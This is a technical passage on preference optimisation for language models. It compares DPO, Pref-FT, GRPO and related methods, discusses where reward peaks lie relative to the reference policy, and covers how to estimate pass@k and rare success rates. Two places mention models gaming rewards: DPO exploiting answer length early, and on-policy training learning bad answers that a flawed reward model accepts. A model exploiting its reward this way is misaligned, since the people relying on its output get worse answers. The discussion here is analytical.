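Length is also quick to learn. In the dialogue experiment, answers had almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate (with GPT-4 as judge) peaked then. Park and colleagues then added $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ inside DPO's logistic function, which weakens the update from pairs whose preferred answer is longer. With this change the win rate kept rising over two epochs, and the final policy gave better, shorter answers and was closer to the reference policy. They think ordinary DPO exploits length early and fails to learn harder features of quality. If so, the length tasks measure how fast each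 method learns the easiest feature.

Model size probably adds to this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that weaker models extrapolate along length much more than stronger ones, and that models of every size extrapolate much more when the KL budget is small. It hypothesizes that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. A policy of 1.4 billion parameters, like the one in the length tasks, would be likely to behave this way.

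Extrapolation works on Min Length because the reward keeps rising as answers get shorter, all the way to an empty answer. Suppose instead that the best length were 40 tokens and the reference policy hardly ever wrote fewer than 40. The shorter answer would still win in nearly every pair, so the training data would be almost identical to those of Min Length, and offline DPO would presumably end at one token again. On-policy sampling would not correct this, because the reward model would have learned from the same pairs that shorter is always better. Correcting it would require new preference labels for answers below 40 tokens.

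## Results on real preference data and on reasoning tasks

The reward function behind real preferences is unknown, so researchers cannot calculate where it peaks. Tajwar and colleagues compared their methods on two public preference datasets in 2024. Later work used maths and coding problems, where a program can check each answer and researchers can estimate by sampling how often a model already answers correctly.

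### DPO against Pref-FT in 2024

| | AlpacaFarm | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GPT-3.5 answers |
| Source of the pairs | two answers per prompt from the reference policy | answers from several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Judge | AlpacaFarm's reward model of human preferences | UltraRM, a reward model based on LLaMA2-13B |

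Both tests measured how much the average reward, as scored by the judge, rose over the reference policy. DPO gained more than Pref-FT on both datasets, and much more on UltraFeedback. Tajwar and colleagues show these gains only as plots. They also repeated the AlpacaFarm test with stale samples. On-policy RWR and REINFORCE both got less reward when they drew larger batches and so trained on older answers.

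The comparison was not entirely even, because the listed settings for DPO allow up to 20 combinations (five learning rates and four values of $\beta$), while those for Pref-FT include only four learning rates. On AlpacaFarm, the judge had also labelled the training pairs, so the result shows how well each method satisfies one neural reward model. This is a fair test of optimisation, but it provides little evidence about human preferences.

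DPO's lead on AlpacaFarm also doesn't depend on a far peak. On pairs from the reference policy, Pref-FT is at best a best-of-2 method. For any distribution of rewards with standard deviation $s$, the better of two draws beats the average by at most

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r_1,r_2)]-\mathbb{E}[r]\;\le\;\frac{s}{\sqrt3}\approx0.58\,s.$$

Pref-FT is subject to this limit whether the peak is near or far, but DPO is not. The limit does not apply on UltraFeedback, because other models wrote the answers and many were probably better than the reference policy's own. DPO's larger gain on UltraFeedback is the stronger evidence for a negative gradient.

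Tajwar and colleagues also compared their results with the published ranking on the AlpacaFarm benchmark. In that ranking, supervised methods that condition on a good or bad label did not beat ordinary fine-tuning, on-policy supervised methods did somewhat better, and offline DPO and PPO did best. This supports their ranking of the methods, but it doesn't test whether the ranking changes with how far the reward peak is from the reference policy.

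### A far peak inferred from length

Neither 2024 test measured how likely the highest-reward responses were under the reference policy. Tajwar and colleagues inferred that these responses were unlikely, citing *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that preference labels usually favour much longer responses. They concluded that the reward's mode differs from that of human data, "and hence, any reference policy".

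A preference for the longer of two answers shows the direction of improvement but not the distance to the best length. Suppose the lengths of a reference policy's answers are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and people like answers of 250 tokens best. The longer answer wins whenever the two lengths add up to less than 500, which happens in 92% of pairs. Despite this extreme length bias, about 24% of the reference policy's answers are already within 25 tokens of the ideal length, so this is a near-peak task.

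Generalizing from human data to "any reference policy" is also doubtful, because the reference policy in the UltraFeedback test had learned from GPT-3.5's answers, not human ones. A histogram of that policy's answer lengths, next to the judge's average score at each length, would have helped settle this. It would also have shown how much of DPO's gain came from longer answers, which matters because ordinary DPO roughly doubled answer length in the dialogue experiment described earlier.

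A real dataset whose best responses are likely under the reference policy would have provided the missing contrast. For this, Tajwar and colleagues rely on Sharma and colleagues' *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), which compared supervised and contrastive fine-tuning on data written by language models. They report that the approaches did about equally well, and attribute this to the AI's preferences agreeing with the responses the same AI had written.

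But this explanation puts the peak in a likely region of the *data*, and condition C1 is about the reference policy. If a different model wrote the data, the peak can be common in the dataset and rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose the dataset in the three-answer example came from another model and contained long, medium and short answers in proportions $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8)$. About 86% of the winners would be short, so a policy that fits them would go from 1% short answers to 86% without a negative gradient. On this reading, Sharma and colleagues found that supervised training was good enough on a far-peak task with low data overlap, which is where Tajwar and colleagues recommend a negative gradient most strongly. The position of the peak was an assumption here too, so we can't tell from this result which of the two readings is right.

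### Positive weights on fresh samples

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that only raises likelihoods, and reports that it consistently outperformed both standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and online preference learning. This suggests that the negative gradient isn't essential for a far peak, since a method without it would otherwise be expected to struggle on real preference data.

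Their method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), draws responses from the current policy $\pi_t$ and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}e^{A(x,y)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $A$ is the reward minus the average reward for the prompt. Both weights are positive. The loss comes from an objective with two KL penalties, one towards $\pi_0$ with share $\alpha$ and one towards $\pi_t$ with share $1-\alpha$. Each round's optimum is proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}$, and DAR takes forward-KL steps towards it. The two penalties themselves are reverse KLs.

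If every round reaches its optimum exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{c_t r/\beta}$, with $c_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,c_t+1$. Since $c_t$ starts at zero and approaches $1/\alpha$, the policy converges to the ordinary tilted target with the smaller temperature $\alpha\beta$. At $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the probability of the short answer in the running example rises from 1% to 3% after one round, 17% after five and 33% after ten, approaching the 43% it has under the $\beta=0.2$ target.

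DAR can therefore end where a plain KL penalty with a smaller $\beta$ would, but it moves there in small steps, which makes the weights much less extreme. With 100 samples in the reference proportions, the effective sample size is about 95 in the first round at $\beta=1$, compared with about five for offline RWR aimed at the $\beta=0.2$ target in one step. Drawing fresh samples and using a nearby target removes much of the noise that offline RWR has when the peak is far away, without any push-down.

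It is hard to say how much DAR's success says about the sign of the update, because its treatment of the reference differs from the baselines' as well. He, Qu and colleagues show that this matters by adding the second penalty to PPO, on a dataset of requests for help. Over 1,000 test prompts, with the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct as judge, they found:

| Method | Mean reward | Wins against the reference policy | Wins against PPO |
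|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | |
| PPO with both penalties | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| PPO with both penalties and clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

A smaller effective $\beta$ could explain part of this gain, but the two-penalty versions also reached higher reward at equal KL from the reference. Comparing DAR to on-policy DPO with the same moving reference would be a cleaner test of the sign.

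He, Qu and colleagues motivate their method with the far-peak problem, arguing that PPO can't explore high-reward regions that have too little support under the reference policy. Their opening figure is a drawing of such a region, and they did not measure how much probability $\pi_0$ gave to the responses that DAR ended up favoring.

### Moving the start closer to the peak

On maths and coding tasks, the reward peak is the set of correct answers. A model's pass@1, its success rate with one attempt per problem, is the probability it assigns to the peak, averaged over problems. Papers also report pass@$k$, the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem with success probability $p$ contributes $1-(1-p)^k$ to the pass@$k$ average.

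*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes how likely the best responses are before reinforcement learning begins. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the likelihood of every demonstration, including those the model already produces easily, and this can take probability away from other useful answers. TailSFT records each demonstration's loss under the initial model, then at each training step skips the demonstrations in the batch whose loss has fallen most since the start. In the idealised version, training on a response stops once its probability reaches a fixed multiple of its initial value.

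They prove that this rule, with the best choice of multiple, gives coverage at least as good as both standard fine-tuning and the best rule that stops at a fixed probability. Coverage is the tail measure from the coverage profile, and the proof assumes that the ideal policy is the initial one restricted to rewarded responses. The guarantee against standard fine-tuning is automatic, since the rule never stops anything when the multiple is large enough, so the informative comparison is with a fixed probability.

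A small experiment on graphs shows a trade-off between pass@1 and pass@8. Each prompt describes a graph with eight valid paths between two points. Pretraining teaches a small model to pick one at random, and fine-tuning then rewards a single path. That path starts with a probability of about one eighth, so eight draws from an ideal pretrained model would find it 66% of the time. Standard fine-tuning achieved the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but all three filtering rules had substantially higher pass@8. TailSFT did slightly worse than the simpler filters, because every example had the same room to improve and the initial loss added only noise.

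TailSFT raised the pass@16 of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, by up to 16.8 points. Pass@1 rose on nine combinations and fell on the other nine. Malladi and colleagues then ran the policy-gradient method GRPO with four attempts per prompt. The table covers three of their five matched comparisons. MBPP+ is a set of short programming problems, AIME is an American maths competition, and MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

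| Task and fine-tuning method | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, standard | 53.0% | 69.6% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| MBPP+, TailSFT | 51.4% | 73.5% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| MATH level 5, standard | 24.8% | 57.7% | 66.4% | 83.8% |
| MATH level 5, TailSFT | 25.2% | 60.3% | 69.2% | 87.1% |
| AIME, standard | 3.7% | 14.4% | 15.2% | 32.8% |
| AIME, TailSFT | 4.0% | 15.6% | 18.3% | 36.1% |

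The TailSFT start led to a higher pass@1 after GRPO in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. On MBPP+, its pass@1 was lower before GRPO, but its pass@16 was higher by 4.1, 3.4 and 1.2 points on the three fine-tuning datasets. After GRPO, its pass@1 leads on those datasets were 3.9, 2.7 and 1.6 points, respectively. Three comparisons are few, but here researchers both varied and measured the probability of the peak, and the more probable peak gave the better result.

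Both arms used GRPO, so the experiment compares starting points, not training methods. The result is consistent with on-policy learning starting slowly when correct answers rarely appear in the batch. We can't tell from this experiment whether the worse start would have hurt a likelihood method more or less than it hurt GRPO.

The table also helps show how many of the problems a trained model solves were already within its reach. On MBPP+ with standard fine-tuning, GRPO raised pass@1 by 16.5 points and pass@16 by only 1.2, so nearly all of the gain came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve within 16 attempts. On the maths tasks, pass@16 rose by 17 points or more, so GRPO also enabled the model to solve problems it had usually failed in 16 attempts. The model may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally. A 1% chance of success per attempt gives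 only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and training on other problems may have been enough to raise the chance per attempt.

Success rates vary widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. On about a quarter of MBPP+ problems, all 16 attempts failed, which would almost never happen if every problem had the average success probability of 53%. The benchmark therefore contains many near-peak prompts and a substantial number of far-peak ones. Calling the whole dataset "near" or "far" loses this distinction, as does averaging a method comparison over it.

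Malladi and colleagues also give a ratio that predicts when their filter helps. They take the problems that the base model solves in more than 5% but less than 95% of sets of 16 attempts. They convert each problem's pass@1 before and after standard fine-tuning into an expected pass@16, then divide the sum of the falls by the sum of the rises. Suppose pass@1 goes from 5% to 1% on one problem and from 15% to 60% on another. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 30.5%, but expected pass@16 falls by 0.41 on the first problem and rises by only 0.07 on the second, so the ratio is about 5.5. In all 11 cases where the ratio exceeded 1, TailSFT improved coverage on these problems or left it essentially unchanged. It also helped in several cases with a lower ratio.

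### Stale samples in reasoning runs

Reasoning tasks also provide a test of on-policy sampling at a larger scale than the 2024 experiments. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, trained two Qwen base models on maths problems with several variants of GRPO. In the on-policy runs they made one update from each batch of 256 answers. In the off-policy runs they split the batch into eight parts and made eight updates before sampling again. The scores are average accuracies over five maths benchmarks:

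| Method | Qwen2.5-32B, on-policy | Qwen2.5-32B, off-policy | Qwen3-14B, on-policy | Qwen3-14B, off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.6% | 47.3% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| 80/20 | 50.7% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 55.9% |
| Lp-Reg | 52.5% | 50.6% | 60.2% | 57.1% |

The 80/20 method updates only the fifth of tokens where the policy is least certain, and Lp-Reg is the paper's own method. Fresh samples scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by up to 6.3 points. This agrees with the length experiments, but nobody varied the peak here, so we can't say whether fresh samples mattered more on the harder problems. Each score is the best that the run reached during training, which makes unstable runs look better than they are.

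### Pushing down rare but useful tokens

GRPO is a signed method. If one of the eight answers in a group is wrong, it gets a normalised advantage of −2.65 and the seven correct answers get +0.38 each. Every token in the wrong answer, including sensible ones, receives −2.65.

Huang, Xu and colleagues think this harms the model's use of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which can open a new line of reasoning. They found that during GRPO training, the model came to sample these words mostly at high probabilities, where it was already confident. An entropy bonus didn't fix the problem. It made unrelated words such as "cost" more common, and average accuracy fell to 50.4% for Qwen3-14B and 23.3% for Qwen2.5-32B.

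Lp-Reg adds a penalty at tokens that the policy rarely samples and that appear in below-average answers. It builds a proxy distribution by removing next-token candidates whose probability is below 2% of the most likely candidate's and rescaling the rest. The penalty is the KL divergence from the proxy to the policy. The policy learned faster when the penalty was applied only to wrong answers than when it was applied to all answers, which fits the suspicion that negative updates cause the harm.

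These results show a harm from the negative gradient that could not be seen in the preference experiments. They resemble coverage collapse at the level of single tokens. But a word like "wait" is not a reward peak, and a correct answer may be likely or unlikely whether or not it contains such a word. Huang, Xu and colleagues measured the probabilities of these words, not of the correct solutions.

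### KL penalties and KL direction

The same paper directly compares the two directions of the KL penalty. The forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{proxy}\,\|\,\pi)$, gave clearly better accuracy than the reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{proxy})$. Huang, Xu and colleagues explain that the reverse direction forces the policy to imitate the proxy strictly, even though the proxy is only a rough guide, while the forward direction only stops the policy from discarding plausible tokens.

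The penalty pulls the policy towards an edited copy of itself, and the reward enters both runs through the same GRPO term. The comparison doesn't depend on where the reward peak is, so it isn't evidence that forward KL is better than reverse KL at reaching one.

Even as a test of penalties, the experiment is flawed because the proxy gives zero probability to tokens that the policy still produces. The reverse KL as written is therefore infinite, and its result depends on how the code handles those zeros.

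The forward penalty is also simpler than it looks. Let $S$ be the total probability of the tokens that the filter keeps. In the on-policy runs the proxy comes from the current policy, so each kept token has proxy probability $\pi/S$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{proxy}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{\text{kept}}\frac{\pi}{S}\log\frac1S=-\log S.$$

Minimising this raises the kept tokens' combined probability. With a separate logit for each token, the upward step for a kept token is proportional to its current probability. If the most likely token has probability 0.90 and "wait" has 0.08, the step for the most likely token is about eleven times as large. The direct effect is to suppress the noise tokens rather than to favour rare useful ones. In the off-policy runs the proxy stays fixed for eight updates, so the penalty can pull "wait" back up if the intervening updates have pushed it down. Lp-Reg still kept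 such words more frequent than plain GRPO did, so something in the on-policy runs protected them, perhaps the parameters that tokens share.

A penalty towards the original reference policy is a different thing again, and its effect depends on details that papers often leave in the code. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that the usual GRPO implementation charges each token only for its own departure from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An early token also changes which tokens come later. The correct policy-gradient weight for token $i$ under a reverse-KL penalty is

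$$A-\beta\sum_{j\ge i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})},$$

where $A$ is the answer's normalised advantage. Suppose a token is exactly as likely as under the reference, but leads into a passage of 50 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.1 each. The usual penalty charges that token nothing, while the full one charges it $5\beta$.

Yao and colleagues also show that GRPO's normalisation changes the reward objective. With right-or-wrong rewards, and exact averages instead of small-group estimates, the update for a prompt with success probability $p$ follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. A rise from 1% to 2% then increases the objective about four times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, so GRPO gives extra weight to prompts where correct answers are unlikely. This only helps in groups that contain a correct answer. At $p=0.01$ with four attempts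 per group, about 4% of groups do.

The change also affects where training ends. For a reverse-KL penalty and a reference success probability $p_0$, the ordinary objective has its optimum where

$$1=\beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right].$$

At $p_0=0.01$ and $\beta=0.2$ this gives $p=0.60$, the success rate of the tilted target. GRPO's normalisation replaces the 1 on the left with $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is larger than the right-hand side for every $p$, so the objective keeps rising until $p=1$. Two experiments with the same $\beta$ and the same reference can therefore have very different optimal policies if only one normalises the reward.

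Yao and colleagues corrected the reverse-KL penalty towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by adding the sum over later tokens after the normalisation. On maths problems, this improved pass@16 in their main large-model setting, and it kept the policy closer to the reference and its output more varied than the usual penalties did. They compared only ways of computing this penalty, and didn't vary the direction of the divergence or sort the problems by how likely a correct answer was at the start.

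## How to tell which case a real task is in

Few of the experiments on real data measured how likely the best responses were before training. Someone choosing a method can measure this and check the other conditions in the claim, usually with less compute than a full training run.

In a made-up example, a company wants its model to answer billing questions in at most 50 words and state the correct amount. A script can check both requirements. The reference policy usually writes about 180 tokens. Its answers pass the script 4% of the time on 300 of the 500 test prompts, 0.1% of the time on another 150, and one time in a billion on the last 50. The company doesn't know these rates. It also has 10,000 preference pairs on similar questions. In half of the pairs, both answers come from the reference policy, and in the other half, both come from an older, terser model.

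### Sampling the reference policy

The most direct test is to draw many answers per prompt from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, score them, and plot the share of prompts with at least one success against the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an even chance of one success takes

$$N=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts, which is about 17 at 4% and about 693 at 0.1%. For a 95% chance the numbers are 74 and 2,995.

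A single set of $n$ draws gives the whole curve up to $n$. If $c$ of the draws succeeded, a random selection of $k$ of them contains no success with probability $\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With two successes in 16 draws, the estimated pass@8 for that prompt is 0.77. When the reward is a graded score, the trainer can sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and estimate the average best-of-$k$ reward as

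$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} r_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the expected best of two is 4.33. If the expected best score stays flat as more answers are sampled, either ordinary answers are already about as good as answers get, or better ones never appear in the samples. Scoring a few good answers written by people will usually show which is true.

For the billing task, the true curve is:

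| Attempts | 4% prompts | 0.1% prompts | Last 50 prompts | All prompts | If every prompt had the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.1% | 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 48% | 1.6% | 0% | 29% | 33% |
| 100 | 98% | 9.5% | 0% | 62% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0% | 79% | 100% |

The last two columns diverge after the first attempt because the prompts differ in difficulty, and no prompt has a success rate close to the 2.4% average.

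Drawing 1,000 answers for every prompt would take 500,000 answers, or about 90 million tokens. The company could instead start with 16 per prompt, go up to 100 only where nothing has succeeded, and then to 1,000 where there is still no success. On average this takes about 210,000 answers and leaves about 105 prompts without a success, of which 55 have a success rate of 0.1% and 50 are the nearly impossible ones. The company can't separate the two groups, since zero successes in 1,000 draws is consistent with any rate up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

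Stopping at the first success also distorts the rates. About two of the prompts with a 0.1% success rate will succeed by luck in the first 16 draws, giving them a naive estimate of 6%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a likelihood that allows for unequal numbers of attempts. Their procedure keeps sampling the hardest problems, fits a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the success rates, and calculates pass@$k$ from the fit. With 10,000 samples in total, its estimates were closer to the true curve than those of earlier methods.

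One of those earlier methods extrapolates the failure rate along a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose the failure rate after $k$ attempts is $0.5/k+0.1/k^{0.1}$. A line through its values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a failure rate of 0.6% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 5.1%.

Any forecast of pass@k for k larger than the number of draws per prompt depends on assumptions like these. Suppose the company drew one answer per prompt and half of them passed. Every prompt might have a 50% success rate, or half the prompts might always succeed and the others never. Pass@10 is 99.9% in the first case and 50% in the second. Drawing a second answer per prompt would help tell the two cases apart, but adding more prompts with one draw each would not.

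Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the success counts from $n$ draws per prompt determine pass@$k$ up to $k=n$ but, apart from special cases, not beyond. They then use public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be consistent with the counts from only 16. For Llama-3-70B on MATH problems, these range from 0.003% to 7.6%, and the measured rate is 3.1%. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

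The beta fit did badly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It predicted a failure rate of 0.001% at 1,000 attempts, compared with about 0.2% in the data. The smooth beta curve could not account for a single hard problem, which had a success rate of 0.13% and caused nearly all of the failures. Every other problem had a success rate above 20%.

### Coverage profiles and very rare successes

The per-prompt success rates $p$ also give a coverage profile. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate this profile in general, because it requires the probability of each response under an unknown target distribution. With a right-or-wrong reward, though, the target can be defined as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ restricted to successful answers. Each successful answer is then exactly $1/p$ times likelier under the target than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of prompts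 with $p\le 1/N$.

For the billing task, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 1 up to $N=25$, 0.4 from there to 1,000, and 0.1 from there to a billion. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap in reward between best-of-$N$ and the target is of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. On this task, best-of-100 fails on 38% of prompts, which is close to the $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ of 0.4.

The KL divergence from the target to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is much less informative. It is 6.1 nats, the same as if every prompt had a success rate of 0.23%. The bound from Chen and colleagues, $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$, is 1.7 at $N=100$, so it rules nothing out. Response coverage, as Huang and colleagues define it, would be about 100 million, almost entirely because of the last 50 prompts.

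For those 50 prompts, sampling can only give an upper bound. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes two approaches that aim for better estimates. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and corrects for the search by reweighting, but it is likely to fail when no triggering input turns up. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates the probability from it.

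Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A probability of $10^{-8}$, for example, becomes eight steps, each with probability 1/10. At each step the algorithm keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output, copies them and perturbs the copies. In tests on transformers with one, two and four layers, splitting was less biased than activation extrapolation, which tended to overestimate. Extrapolation could still score better if underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. These tests estimated how often one particular token would be the model's top choice across random inputs, for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. A trainer needs the probability of a whole set of long answers to one prompt, and it is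 not yet known whether these methods can estimate that.

A simple form of importance sampling should work, though, because computing the probability of an answer under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ takes only one forward pass. The company can add "answer in under 50 words" to the prompt, sample answers from this instructed version $q$, and average $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$ over the draws, counting failures as zero. If half the draws succeed and each success is 500 million times more likely with the instruction than without it, the estimate is one in a billion. The estimate will usually be too low when the instructed model writes only some of the kinds of successful answer that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce.

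### The likelihood of winners and losers

One forward pass over the preference data gives each answer's log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can show whether people prefer unlikely answers. Total log-probabilities mostly reflect length. At 0.5 nats per token, a 60-token answer has a total of −30 nats and a 180-token answer −90, even though the billing model writes long answers far more often. Per-token averages are better, but later tokens tend to be easier to predict, so the comparison should be between answers of similar length.

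This test is weak when both answers came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the three-answer example, where the short answer is best and has a probability of 1%, the log-probability of winners is on average only 0.13 nats lower than that of losers, because most pairs are two long answers. On real text, the difference in log-probability between two answers can easily have a standard deviation of 20 nats across pairs. Even 10,000 pairs would then give a standard error of 0.2 nats, which is larger than the effect.

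Controlling for length can also hide what people prefer. If the company finds no difference between winners and losers of equal length, the reason might be that the script mostly rewards brevity. Looking at the surprisal of individual tokens under the reference policy helps here. If ordinary tokens in a successful short answer have a surprisal of about 0.5 nats each and the token that ends the answer has a surprisal of 5, then most of the distance comes from the decision to stop. Training might shift that decision quickly, because it is similar across prompts.

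### The overlap between the dataset and the reference policy

Tajwar and colleagues measure data overlap by average density, which a few short answers can dominate. A more robust check is to draw one new answer per prompt from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and train a small classifier to distinguish these from an equal number of dataset answers. The best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of answers under the two distributions. An accuracy of 50% on held-out answers is consistent with full overlap. For the three-answer policy and a dataset with proportions $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8)$, the best possible accuracy is 90%.

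If the classifier gets 71% right on the billing data, separate classifiers for each source might get 50% on the half from the reference policy and 92% on the half from the older model. The trainer should then treat the two halves differently. Checking which features the classifier uses also helps, since a stray formatting mark can produce near-perfect accuracy even when the responses don't differ in any way that matters for training.

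The company should also run its script on the dataset, because low overlap doesn't show whether the dataset contains the peak. If the older model passes a third of the time on prompts like the first 450 and never on prompts like the last 50, about 3,200 of the 20,000 answers would pass. About 27% of the winners would pass, compared with 2.4% of the reference policy's own answers.

### Whether pushing down the loser lowers the winner

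Likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the winners' probability, depends on how similar the gradients of the two answers' log-likelihoods are. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) works out what a small DPO step on one pair does in each case:

| Inner product of the two gradients | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| smaller than both squared gradient lengths | rises | falls |
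| larger than the winner's squared length, smaller than the loser's | falls | falls further |
| larger than the loser's squared length, smaller than the winner's | rises further | rises |

The test requires computing both gradients for a few hundred pairs, which takes two backward passes per pair and enough memory to hold two full gradients. The CHES score of Razin and colleagues is a substitute that needs only one forward pass over the dataset. Comparing just the final hidden vectors of the two answers would take even less compute, but in their experiments it failed to predict drops in the preferred answer's likelihood.

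Length affects both versions of the test. Longer losing responses tend to raise the CHES score, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version for filtering. On their refusal data, the normalised score tended to be higher for pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals than for pairs with one of each.

Suppose a typical billing pair has a 60-token winner and a 180-token loser. The gradient of the winner's log-likelihood has a squared length of 1, the loser's has 9, and their inner product is 1.5. DPO then changes the winner's log-likelihood in proportion to $1-1.5$ and the loser's in proportion to $1.5-9$, so both fall. SimPO, a contrastive loss that divides each log-likelihood by the answer's length, triples the winner's weight relative to the loser's. The changes become proportional to $3-1.5$ and $4.5-9$, so the winner's log-likelihood rises and the loser's falls.

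A predicted fall is only a warning, because on a far-peak task it can also be a sign of success. The test covers one pair and one step, and other pairs can change the result, for example when one pair's winner is another's loser. To find out where the probability goes, the trainer has to train briefly and look at samples.

### A pilot at matched KL

The pilot trains Pref-FT and DPO on the same small set of pairs, say 2,000, and saves several checkpoints of each. For every checkpoint, the trainer samples new answers and measures their true reward and the checkpoint's KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. Comparing reward at equal KL keeps DPO from scoring higher merely because it moved further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Tajwar and colleagues did this for their bandit, but not in their main comparison on AlpacaFarm and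 UltraFeedback.

It helps to know the smallest KL that could achieve a given success rate. To raise it from $p$ to $s$, a policy must move at least

$$s\log\frac{s}{p}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-p}.$$

Raising the success rate to 50% requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least 0.94 nats if the starting rate is 4%, 2.8 nats if it is 0.1%, and 9.7 nats if it is one in a billion. A method that diverges much more than this is also changing things that don't affect success, such as wording.

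If all pairs come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a tie between DPO and Pref-FT is weak evidence about which case the task is in. A perfectly fitted Pref-FT can move at most 0.19 nats from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the first steps of the two methods differ only in size. A more informative test is to train DPO past 0.19 nats and check whether the true reward keeps rising. Adding best-of-$N$ on fresh samples to the pilot would also show how far a method can get without lowering the probability of rejected responses.

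The billing pairs come from two sources, so Pref-FT can move further. Suppose that at 3 nats on the 4% prompts, 29% of Pref-FT's answers pass and 33% of DPO's do. With one answer per prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the gap is within noise. At 8 nats, DPO reaches 61% by going beyond its data, while Pref-FT stays near 30% because only about 32% of the winners on such prompts pass. On the last 50 prompts, neither method produces a success.

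### What can mislead

Errors in a reward model matter most when success is rare. Suppose the company had no script, and its reward model accepted every good answer and 1% of bad ones. On the 4% prompts the measured success rate would be 5%, and about four in five accepted answers would be good. On the 0.1% prompts the measured rate would be 1.1%, and only 9% of accepted answers would be good. On the last 50 prompts it would be 1%, with essentially no good answers, and on-policy training would teach the policy to produce bad answers that the reward model accepts. To check for this problem, people can judge the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers. The average score of the chosen answer can only rise as the number of answers grows, but people's approval may peak and then fall.

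The KL weight can make a far peak look like a failure of the method. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the tilted target's success rate is

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

| | Start at 4% | Start at 0.1% | Start at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at $\beta=0.5$ | 24% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Target at $\beta=0.2$ | 86% | 13% | about 0 |
| Target at $\beta=0.1$ | 99.9% | 96% | 0.002% |

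At $\beta=0.5$, a method that reached its target exactly would hardly improve on the 0.1% prompts, so all such methods would tie there in a pilot. The trainer should calculate the target before interpreting a tie.

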